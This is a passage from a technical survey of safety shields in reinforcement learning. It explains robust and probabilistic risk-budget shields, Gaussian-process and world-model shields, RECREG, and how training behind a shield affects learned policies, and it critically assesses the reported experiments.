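The worst case is sometimes the lower end of an interval. In the drone grid, suppose the data put the probability of a gust between 0.02 and 0.08. Flying east from 2B ends in a crash if there is no gust on the first move and one on the second. The worst case combines the lowest probability for the first gust with the highest for the second, which gives 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.078. If gusts are equally likely everywhere, the true risk can't exceed 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074. The calculation is slightly too cautious because it picks the worst value separately for each state and action.

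### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield for robust MDPs that limits the risk over a whole run. It tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent is still allowed. At each decision, the agent proposes an action (or probabilities over actions) and a new budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected new budget, under the worst transition probabilities in the set, is no higher than the current one. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so a failed state needs a budget of 1.

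In the chain, the budget starts at 0.15, and the data show that B fails at most 11.4% of the time. An agent that chooses B can carry a budget of about 0.04 into the next decision, because 0.114 × 1 + 0.886 × 0.04 is just under 0.15. That is only enough to choose B again with a probability of about 0.35.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound whichever probabilities in the set are the true ones. It is also optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe throughout the set, the shield allows one that earns at least as much reward. Optimality requires exact values for the lowest achievable risks. If the shield uses approximate upper bounds instead, the agent may lose some reward, up to a limit given by the theorem.

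This is consistent with the coin-toss example of Heck and colleagues, in which no shield could be both safe and fully permissive, because the agent now has to divide its budget before the coin lands. With a limit of 0.5, it can assign a budget of 1 to the left side and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The shield therefore no longer has to assume what the agent would have done on the other side.

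The safety guarantee carries over to the real environment at the confidence level of the intervals, as long as the environment doesn't change later. More data narrows the intervals, and the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy could earn.

The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a gridworld and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level in all of them. With few samples, however, the agents earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. With many samples, rewards came close to those obtained with known probabilities. Agents using a shield based on point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

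Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated for three seeds. Even 15 safe episodes are consistent with a failure rate of 18%. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence against point estimates than for the robust shields, whose safety depends mainly on the proof.

### Shielding from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent can't collect its own data. Galesloot and colleagues consider the case where the engineer wants to improve on an existing controller, the baseline policy, using only a fixed dataset that the controller produced. They assume the engineer knows which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe and which are targets.

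The method builds on SPIBB, an algorithm that changes the baseline policy only for actions that occur often enough in the dataset. With high probability, the new policy performs at least about as well as the baseline. This guarantee covers only reward, so the new policy may be unsafe if the baseline is. The shield therefore removes every action whose worst-case probability of leading safely to a target is too low.

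This shield ignores risks the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. As a result, it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, and neither did the earlier thresholds on single actions.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. In most cases, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data.

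A fixed dataset also restricts which actions the shield can allow. If the baseline policy used B only 20 times, the margin of error is 0.30, and the shield blocks B even if B never failed. The upper limit would fall to 0.15 only after 82 uses without failure. A cautious baseline policy therefore provides little evidence about risky actions that might be worth taking.

### Gaussian processes for continuous states

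Counting outcomes only works if the same states recur often. A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its model has to predict what will happen in one state from what happened in similar ones. A Gaussian process predicts the next state this way and also estimates the uncertainty of the prediction, which is small near earlier observations and grows with distance from them.

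*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* simulates a Gaussian process model forward under a linear fallback policy. The shield computes a sequence of ellipsoids that contain the state with high probability, rather than a single path. It allows the action if every ellipsoid satisfies the safety constraints and the last one lies in an invariant set of the fallback policy.

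Each check has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. If each is 0.0001, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be at least 0.9. The proof also assumes that the robot starts in the invariant set, that small changes in the state have limited effects, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that its errors are close to normally distributed.

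The table shows the average return and the probability of staying safe at the end of training for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO with Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 (safe: 1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Drive up a mountain without hitting a wall behind | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
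| Steer round an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The shielded agents were safe in all ten tasks by the end of training, but they committed violations early on, before the model's uncertainty estimates became reliable. They also had an advantage in the comparison, because only they started with a working fallback policy.

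The result for the hopping robot is weaker than it looks. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the policy contributed nothing to the return of 1,000, which came entirely from the bonus for staying upright.

### Simulating the future in a learned world model

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a shield for agents that see only camera images. The shield uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures under the current policy. If too many contain a violation, a fallback policy takes over.

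Estimating the risk to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 738 simulated futures, provided the world model is accurate enough. For futures of 30 steps, the probability the model gives for any event at the next step must be within 0.0017 of the true probability in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, which may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space. Simulating more futures doesn't correct the world model's errors. The fallback policy is also a neural network that learns during training, so it is unreliable at first.

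The shield was compared with an agent that uses the same kind of world model and a Lagrangian penalty. The results are for the shield with the simplest of three added cost penalties, and the violations are totals over training.

| Safety Gym task | Shield: return | Shield: violations | Lagrangian: return | Lagrangian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 17.32 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 24,996 |
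| Point robot, harder course | 10.64 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 52,157 |
| Car, easier course | 8.87 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 28,639 |

The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63% but also lowered reward. That is a useful improvement, but the agent still committed thousands of violations, far more than most people would expect from an agent described as "shielded".

### RECREG: one method with three levels of knowledge

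*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) works out how the guarantee depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. The method trains two policies at once, one to maximise reward and a fallback to minimise the probability of failure. The shield allows an action if the probability of failure, should the agent take it and then switch to the fallback, is below the limit for that step. The limits for the steps add up to the limit for the whole run.

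Dividing the limit equally is simple but can be very restrictive. In the chain, each decision would get 0.15/4 = 0.0375, and the shield would never allow B. RECREG can instead subtract only each step's immediate risk and carry the rest of the limit forward, which allows B once.

In exact mode, the engineer knows the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In model-based mode, the agent estimates them by counting. The guarantee then holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows in proportion to:

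(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A| |S| / δ)

H is the number of steps within which any danger must appear, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, five actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 900 million tries per state-action pair, before constant factors. The theorem shows that enough data would work, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how much to collect.

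In model-free mode, the agent directly learns the probability that an action, followed by the fallback policy, leads to failure within H steps (*ProSh* also relies on a learned estimate of future cost). The learned probability converges to the true value if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. The convergence theorem doesn't bound the number of failures during learning.

In small simulated tasks, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost every case. The exceptions were mainly in larger environments. Even when the competing methods met the requirement, they often earned less reward. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't include failures earlier in training.

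Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, which is designed for known probabilities and, like robust shielding, divides its budget among the next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a gridworld. ProbShield is less restrictive in theory, but its agent must learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act. Robust shielding may well have the same drawback.

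RECREG also works with a world model in place of counts. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, it earned more reward than the competing methods and had a low violation rate. But its limit on the probability of a violation was 0.01 per step, and episodes could last 27,000 steps. Over an episode of that length the limits add up to 270, which is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the full episode.

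### What the methods assume and promise

| Method | What the engineer must supply | What the method promises |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Samples of every action in every state; the possible transitions or their minimum probability | A limit on the risk of the whole run, at a chosen confidence level |
| Shielding from a fixed dataset | The dataset, the possible transitions, the unsafe and target states | A limit on the risk from each state onward, at a chosen confidence level |
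| Gaussian-process shield | A fallback policy, an invariant set and a start inside it | A limit on the risk of the whole run, once the model's uncertainty is reliable |
| World-model shield | A signal that marks unsafe states | A risk estimate for the next few steps, if the world model is accurate everywhere |
| RECREG, model-based | A manageable number of states; a horizon within which dangers show themselves | A limit on the risk of the whole run with high confidence, after enough tries and with an adequate fallback policy |
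| RECREG, model-free | The same | The same limit, but only in the long run |

### Where the first data come from

Collecting data about danger means taking risks. In the chain, the Hoeffding shield can allow B after 738 trials, about 74 of which end in failure. If each failure is a crashed drone, that is a lot of damage for permission to use B once per run. If the shield instead starts without data and blocks everything it can't prove safe, the agent never tries B, so the shield never gets the data it needs to allow it.

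Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling in a simulator, where failures do no harm. The confidence level applies to the simulator, and the guarantee transfers to the real system only if the simulator is accurate. With a fixed dataset, the risks were already taken when the baseline policy collected the data.

The Gaussian-process method can learn on the real system because it starts in a safe region with a fallback policy that works there. The agent can try actions near the edge of what it knows, and each result also reduces the uncertainty about states slightly further out, so the agent can eventually operate in a larger region than the one it started in. This works because similar states behave similarly. The method wouldn't help in the chain, where the agent learns nothing about the risk of B by choosing A.

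An engineer still has to find the first region and the fallback policy. For the hopping robot, the researchers derived the fallback policy from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, so they still needed a model to start. They attribute the limits of their method on such robots to the quality of the fallback policy and the size of the invariant set. Finding large enough sets for complex robots remains an open problem.

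RECREG requires a fallback policy that already keeps the risk within the limit from every initial state. In exact mode, the engineer can compute one before training, if one exists. In the other two modes, the fallback policy starts untrained, so the guarantee doesn't cover the early failures. The required tries also include the most dangerous actions, which a working shield would block.

The world-model shield doesn't assume a safe starting region. Its agent learns about hazards by running into them, and even its best result involved more than 9,000 violations. A team with no simulator, no earlier data and no trusted fallback policy should also expect failures during training.

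## Training with the shield in place

A shield changes the experience an agent learns from. When the shield replaces an action, the environment responds to the replacement instead of the action the agent proposed, and the agent never encounters some dangerous states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this needn't lower the final reward if the shield is good enough, although many researchers have assumed that it slows learning or lowers that reward. The proof covers the policy and the shield running together, so the policy may still be dangerous without the shield.

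### The shield as part of the environment

When the agent proposes action a in state s, the action that takes effect is φ(s, a), which is a itself if a is safe and a safe replacement otherwise. The agent then receives the reward R(s, φ(s, a)) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). These rewards and probabilities define a new MDP, the filtered MDP, in which the shield is part of the environment and every proposal results in a safe action.

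Oh and colleagues prove three results about it:

1. Training is safe, even with an untrained policy, because the shield keeps the agent in the safe set.
2. Convergence proofs carry over. The filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough, still have to hold.
3. The best policy under the shield earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

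To prove the third result, compare the equations for the best achievable value of a state:

with the shield: V(s) = max over all a of [ R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

without it: V(s) = max over safe a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The shield replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. So as a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, and the two equations are equivalent. With a discount factor below 1, they have only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. The shield's choice of substitute doesn't affect this result, although it may affect how fast the agent learns.

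The proof needs these assumptions:

- The shield is perfect, meaning that it replaces an action exactly when that action could take the agent out of the largest safe set.
- The shield doesn't change over time.
- Every episode starts in the safe set.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards don't change, and the rewards are bounded.

"Never fails" means that the probability of failure is zero, so a perfect shield blocks B every time in the four-decision chain. The agent then earns nothing, but the theorem still holds because every other policy that never fails also earns nothing.

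The second assumption excludes many of the shields in the previous section, which become more permissive as data come in. Könighofer and colleagues attach the same condition to their statement about convergence. *FAITH* (2026) trains its shield alongside the policy, so the theorem doesn't cover its training either. An engineer who wants to update a shield can keep it fixed for long stretches and treat each update as a new environment that the policy has to adapt to.

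### What an over-cautious shield costs

In the drone grid from earlier, a building fills rows A to C of column 4. A package worth 1 point is in cell 3C, next to the building, and the drone starts in 1B. The exact shield lets it fly east to 2B, north to 2C and east to 3C. With a gust probability of 0.05, the drone collects the package 95% of the time under the best policy, and misses it only when a gust carries the drone past it on the last move.

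If the engineer adds a margin of one cell, the shield treats 3A, 3B and 3C as part of the building. The drone can then never collect the package, and the best policy under this shield earns 0. If the drone started in 1A, the shield would have no action to allow, because a gust could carry the drone from there to 2B, where every action might end in column 3.

An overly wide safety margin is hard to spot in the logs because training remains safe and still converges. Overrides become rarer and the reward levels off, just as they do under a perfect shield. It helps to record the blocked actions and check a sample of them with a slower, more exact calculation. If most of them would have been harmless, the shield is reducing reward.

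### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, and ran every method with five random seeds.

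An exact shield was infeasible because the car has 40 or more sensor readings, so the experiments used two approximations that share a learned fallback policy. The learned-value shield relies on a network's estimate of whether the car is safe. The simulation-based shield uses the forward-simulation design described earlier, allowing the car up to 100 steps to stop safely.

The simulation-based shield had no violations in either task. The learned-value shield had some, because the network's estimates contain errors, but it had fewer than either unshielded SAC or CPO, the trust-region method for cost budgets.

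In the Goal task, both shielded agents reached about the same return as unshielded SAC within 100,000 steps. CPO's return was much lower at that point, but caught up by convergence. In the Circle task, the agent with the simulation-based shield learned fastest and had the highest return after 150,000 steps, when CPO's was still close to zero. At convergence, CPO matched unshielded SAC and the agent with the learned-value shield, but not the agent with the simulation-based shield.

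The shield probably increased the return in the Circle task by keeping the agent from wasting time on crashes, which let it find good behaviour sooner. It can't have raised the best achievable reward, since an unshielded agent could have chosen the same actions.

The comparison with CPO is less informative than it looks. CPO learns only from data collected by its current policy, which makes it slow by this measure, and its networks had 64 neurons per layer, against 256 for SAC. The researchers also chose the learned-value shield's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best results. Above all, they had already trained the fallback policy for two million steps, at least 13 times the budget for either task. A shield can be reused across many tasks, but an engineer with a single task has to count all of that earlier training. Comparing SAC with and without a shield is fairer,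 and in that comparison the shield did not reduce the final return.

### Which action to store

After the shield overrides an action, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. For example, if a shield in the four-decision chain replaces every B with A, an agent that proposes B carries out A and earns 0.

If the program stores the proposed action, the agent learns that B earns 0. This is correct in the filtered MDP, so the theorem applies. But A also earns 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. An agent that chooses between them at random would fail with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 without the shield.

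If the program stores the executed action, the agent learns that A earns 0, which is correct in the original environment. But the data contain nothing about B, so if the agent's initial estimate for B is above 0, no experience will correct it and the agent will keep proposing B forever. Without the shield, the agent would fail with probability 0.344.

With continuous actions, the same problem affects whole ranges of proposals. For example, if the shield requires the car approaching a wall to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car brakes at that rate and receives the same reward whether the policy proposes a constant speed, gentle acceleration or full throttle. The reward doesn't show the agent that a constant speed was closer to the required braking. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

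When a shield replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, a designer can treat it as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same either way. Aliasing, where the shield maps several proposed actions to the same safe action, harms training more when the shield is a layer of the policy, because the shield's derivative is zero in the directions that the correction removes. With suitable extra terms in the training objective, training with the shield as a policy layer matched or beat training with it in the environment across a range of test environments.

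Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, but the right choice also depends on the algorithm. PPO assumes that the current policy sampled the actions it learns from. This is false when the shield replaces an action, so storing the policy's proposed action is safer for PPO. Algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so they can use the executed action. The program can also record both actions, which adds little overhead and allows the choice to be made later. If the choice is bad, the override rate in the logs never falls, however long training continues.

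### Whether to penalise overrides

A small penalty for each override removes the tie in the chain. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing B earns −0.1 and proposing A earns 0, so the agent learns to choose A with or without the shield. The penalty has to be assigned to the proposed action. If the program stores the executed action and subtracts the penalty from its reward, it penalizes A when the agent proposed B.

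For continuous actions, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction. The car's proposals of 0, 1 and 2 metres per second squared need corrections of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the agent can now tell that the first was the least bad. Markgraf and colleagues report that in earlier studies, including on real quadrotors, agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

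With a perfect shield, the penalty for overrides doesn't change which executed behaviour is best, because some optimal policy proposes only safe actions and never triggers one. But a policy that is still exploring acts partly at random, so it will sometimes trigger an override near the edge of the safe set. A large penalty then drives it further from the edge than safety requires. The run will have almost no overrides, but a lower reward than a run with a smaller penalty.

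*FAITH* leaves safety out of the reward and relies on the policy to adapt to the shield's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise describes policies that learn to avoid needless overrides by experiencing the consequences. This is plausible when an override reduces the agent's reward, as when braking makes a robot late. It can't work in the chain, where an override doesn't reduce the reward. A good reward curve with a persistently high override rate suggests that the task has the same problem and needs a penalty for overrides.

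### Masking or replacing

Masking, or pre-shielding, avoids the credit problem because the agent always executes the action it chose. Könighofer and colleagues point out that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes masking easy to add. Masking requires an algorithm with such a version and, in its simplest form, a finite set of actions.

Replacement works with any algorithm, but it can slow exploration. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield substitute an action similar to the proposed one, or the agent's second choice if the algorithm ranks actions.

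A masked agent never proposes a forbidden action, so its log contains no overrides even if the underlying network would choose a forbidden action every time without the mask. An engineer can detect this by logging how much probability the network gives to forbidden actions before masking. An engineer can also log how many actions remain after masking, because if there is usually only one, the shield usually determines the agent's action.

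### The 880-agent study

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to study the effects of these choices. They used a pendulum task and two spacecraft docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, with ten seeds per configuration. They tested each trained agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

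The table shows results for PPO in the two-dimensional docking task, where the shield enforces speed limits. It checks a safe set computed in advance and switches to a fallback policy at the last moment. "Unsafe steps" is the number of steps per episode that break a limit.

| Training method | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Overrides, shield on | Unsafe steps, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
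| No shield | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Shield | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Shield, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Shield, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

Storing the executed action worked very badly with PPO. The shield overrode these agents at almost every step, and with the shield off, they failed after 18 steps on average. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that overrides near the limits kept the agents from exploring, and the mismatch with PPO's assumptions probably contributed.

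By one definition, an agent is dependent on the shield if its return and success rate drop markedly without it. Agents trained with a shield and no penalty don't seem dependent when judged by success rate, since they dock almost as often with the shield off, but they break a limit on two-thirds of their steps. Tests for dependence should therefore count violations as well as successes.

Another type of shield simulates the fallback policy instead of using a precomputed set. Agents' dependence on this shield was obvious even from the success rate. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained without a penalty docked 92% of the time with the shield on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rate fell less, from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did just as well without the shield. In the pendulum task, the only PPO agents to become dependent were those that learned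 from executed actions. The random seed also mattered, so one agent that doesn't depend on the shield is weak evidence that the next training run will produce another.

Agents trained with shields that switch to a fallback policy at the last moment ended up performing better than those trained with shields that make the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the wider variety of situations an agent experiences when the shield intervenes late. Agents trained with the smallest corrections had their first successes sooner.

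Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no shield were consistently among the best when tested without one. Where training itself has to be safe, the best option was to use a shield and penalize the agent when the shield overrode it. A team that trains in a simulator and wants a policy that can run without a shield may therefore gain little from using one during training.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning. Some of these studies had given the safe agents easier starting positions or tuned settings only for them. Without these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

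### Evidence from adaptive timing

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about shielded training in *Learning When to Act*. Their agents choose a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Long intervals save communication but leave more time for things to go wrong. If the predicted next state is unsafe, the shield switches to a standard linear controller and the shortest interval. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for an override, and its observation includes a flag that shows whether the shield intervened at the previous step.

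To measure the shield's contribution, the researchers trained agents with neither the shield nor the penalty. The table gives the average interval over three seeds.

| Task | With shield and penalty | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the shield, the cart and the quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their target positions. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield helps the agent commit to long intervals. Because they removed the override and the penalty together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. In a harder task with a three-dimensional quadrotor, removing both left the interval almost unchanged but roughly doubled the tilting.

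A Lagrangian agent, which used a learned penalty instead of the hard override, chose intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the shielded agent's in the three simpler tasks. In the two-dimensional quadrotor task, up to 35% of its steps were violations. In the three-dimensional task, it matched the shielded agent and had no violations, so a hard override isn't always better.

The two studies got different results with PPO and SAC. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more from a shield than SAC, whereas Haroon and colleagues couldn't get PPO to work and had no overrides with SAC. The rewards may explain this difference. Hamilton and colleagues reused docking rewards designed for PPO, and SAC hardly ever docked, with or without a shield. Haroon and colleagues used rare, heavy penalties, which are easier to learn from if an algorithm can replay old experience, as SAC does. Neither study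 supports a general rule about which algorithm suits a shield.

When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval in advance, the shield took over on 81% of steps, so the return came mostly from the fallback policy, as it did for the hopping robot in the previous section.

### Where to keep the shield

These results don't contradict the theorem, because it guarantees the behaviour of the policy and shield together, while the tests for dependence measure the policy alone. In the chain where the shield replaces every B with A, a policy that always proposes B is optimal in the filtered MDP because it earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy. Without the shield, the same policy fails with probability 0.344.

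Using the same shield in training and deployment is therefore the natural default, because the theorem covers that arrangement and the policy can learn to work with the interventions. Even a policy that no longer needs the shield in normal conditions may still need it in others. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart-pole system 30% lighter than in training, the shield went from hardly ever intervening to intervening on 14% of steps. A higher override rate in deployment than at the end of training is a sign that conditions have changed.

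Adding a shield only at deployment is simpler, and it may be the only option for a policy that already exists. But the policy may then keep proposing the same unsafe action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made systems switch back and forth between the policy and the shield. In a log, overrides and normal steps alternate rapidly in the same place while the task makes no progress.

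Developers may want to remove the shield after training if it is slow or needs information the deployed agent doesn't have. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of robots whose shield needs the position and proposed action of every robot. For 20 robots, the shield takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the available time, while the policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

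A team of robots trained with SAC behind a shield collided in 98% of episodes once the shield was removed. According to the paper, SAC had overvalued unsafe proposals because the shield had always corrected the consequences, and the policy had never learned how to get out of a near-collision because the training data contained none.

Their remedy addresses each cause. The policy learns only from executed actions, using an algorithm that never estimates the value of actions outside the data. In effect, it imitates the most successful safe actions, so in the chain it would learn A. They also generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, compute the shield's action in each, and train the policy to match it, so no robot has to enter these states during training.

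They prove a bound for robots whose policy sets their velocity directly. The shield enforces the control barrier condition from earlier, dh/dt ≥ −αh, where h is now the distance left before the safety margin begins. If the policy never violates this condition by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robots keep moving. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 5 centimetres, the policy can violate the condition by almost 10 centimetres per second at every step without causing a collision. It is hard to show that ν stays this small in every state the robots reach. The bound on the probability of a collision assumes that the artificial and stored training states cover those states well enough.

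Gadipudi and colleagues ran 1,800 simulated test episodes without a shield, using policies that sensed only their surroundings. There were no collisions, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.17%. A competing method that relies on reward shaping collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same scenes. But when the team gave its own policies a view of the whole scene, three robots among four obstacles collided in 7% to 8% of episodes.

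## Adding a risk budget and network proofs to the shield

A shield can do more if it shares information with the policy, the training method or the verifier. The policy can output a plan for using its permitted risk, and training can use the same safety condition as the shield. A proof about the trained network can show where the shield doesn't need to run.

### Letting the policy spend its risk

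The robust shield described earlier gives the agent a risk budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states at each decision. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for known transition probabilities. In the four-decision chain, suppose the budget is 0.19 and the agent chooses B. One run in ten then fails, and each failed run uses a budget of 1. The surviving runs share what is left:

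(0.19 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.1

This is enough for one more B, after which the budget is 0 and the shield allows only A. Choosing B twice gives a failure probability of 0.19, exactly the original budget.

With a budget of 0.05, the agent cannot choose B with certainty, but it can choose B with probability one half, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent can also spread its risk over several decisions. With a budget of 0.1, it could choose B with probability one half now and carry 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, into the next decision.

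The limit holds for the whole run because the shield accepts a proposal only if the average budget after the step is no higher than the budget before it. The average over all runs therefore never rises above its starting value. Since a failed run has a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, the proportion of failed runs can't exceed that average. The limit doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it holds from the first step of training.

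Like the robust shield, this one doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive, because the agent commits in advance to a maximum risk for each outcome. The policy must therefore learn to propose budgets as well as actions, so an engineer can't simply attach this shield to an existing policy that outputs only actions.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy, even if that policy uses the whole history of the run. The shielded policy needs only the current state and budget, because the budget summarises the part of the history that matters. The proof requires the exact lowest achievable risk from every state. In practice, the shield uses upper bounds on this risk, and the reward approaches the optimum as the bounds become tighter, provided that some policy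 is strictly safer than the limit requires. No policy can be strictly safer than a limit of 0, so if a starting state's true risk is 0 but its upper bound is 0.0001, the shield cannot allow any action.

The policy network never has to mix more than two actions. In the researchers' implementation, it outputs a preferred action, a second action and the new budgets. The agent takes the preferred action if the budget allows it. Otherwise, the program gives the preferred action the highest probability the budget allows and the second action the rest. With a budget of 0.05, B preferred and A second, this produces the coin toss above.

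They tested the shield on six small simulated tasks with permitted failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.05. In the largest, a version of Pacman, the shield used a model that had more than 100,000 states and left out the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. CPO and Lagrangian PPO seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task.

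The shielded agents learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially in two tasks where they had to find a way across or around lava instead of taking the direct route. Learning how to divide the budget may also have slowed them down.

### Requirements about the risk itself

An operator may want the agent to avoid situations with poor prospects, even if it often gets out of them unharmed. For example, a human might have to take over whenever the chance of staying safe falls below 0.6. A requirement that this should rarely happen contains one probability inside another:

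Pr(G [Pr(G ¬unsafe) ≥ 0.6]) ≥ 0.9

In words, with probability at least 0.9, the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 0.6 probability of never becoming unsafe.

This is stricter than an ordinary limit on failure. Suppose one run in ten passes through a state from which the agent fails half the time, and no other runs fail. The failure probability is 0.05, so the agent meets an ordinary safety requirement of 0.95. It doesn't meet the nested version with an outer limit of 0.95, because 10% of runs pass through a state where the chance of staying safe is only 0.5.

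*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the shield to such requirements. The state includes a promised value for each probability in the formula. In the example, these are the chance of never becoming unsafe and the chance of never entering a state with poor prospects. At each decision, the agent proposes promises for the next states, and their averages must support the current promises.

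The shield must also check that some policy can satisfy all the requirements at once. For a single requirement, it only compares the budget with the lowest achievable risk. When requirements are nested, an action that improves one probability may worsen another, so the program calculates the set of achievable combinations of probabilities for each state. It uses repeated backward passes, as for the earlier shields, but longer formulas add dimensions to the sets.

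The resulting shield is safe during training and preserves the best reward achievable under the formula. Like its predecessor, it requires known transition probabilities. The experiments covered four tasks, with outer limits of 0.5 and 0.9 and an inner limit of 0.6. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report only reward curves, with no measured violation rates or comparisons with competing methods, so the safety claim depends on the proof and on the assumption that the program implements it correctly.

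### Replacing the environment model with a cost critic

*ProSh* uses a risk budget without an environment model. A cost critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The budget limits expected cost instead of the probability of failure, so the method also suits harms that add up over a run.

At each step, the policy proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each action. Let x be the current budget and Q(a) the critic's estimate for action a. Without discounting, the shield works as follows:

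1. If the proposed budget for an action is below Q(a), the shield raises it to Q(a).
2. It averages the budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. If this average t is at most x, the proposal stands.
3. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the action b with the lowest estimated cost, which comes from the fallback policy. It gives b an extra probability of λ = (t − x) / (t − Q(b)), which lowers the average budget to x.
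4. If x is less than Q(b), no mixture fits the budget, so the agent takes b with certainty.

In the chain, an accurate critic estimates 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.05 and proposes B. Then λ = (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.5, so the shield replaces B with A half the time.

In the first step, the paper's formal definition uses the larger of the proposed budget and the critic's estimate, but the formula for its neural network version uses the smaller. Only the larger value is consistent with the safety theorem.

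The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If Δ is its largest error for any state and action, and x₀ is the starting budget, then:

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ꜀)

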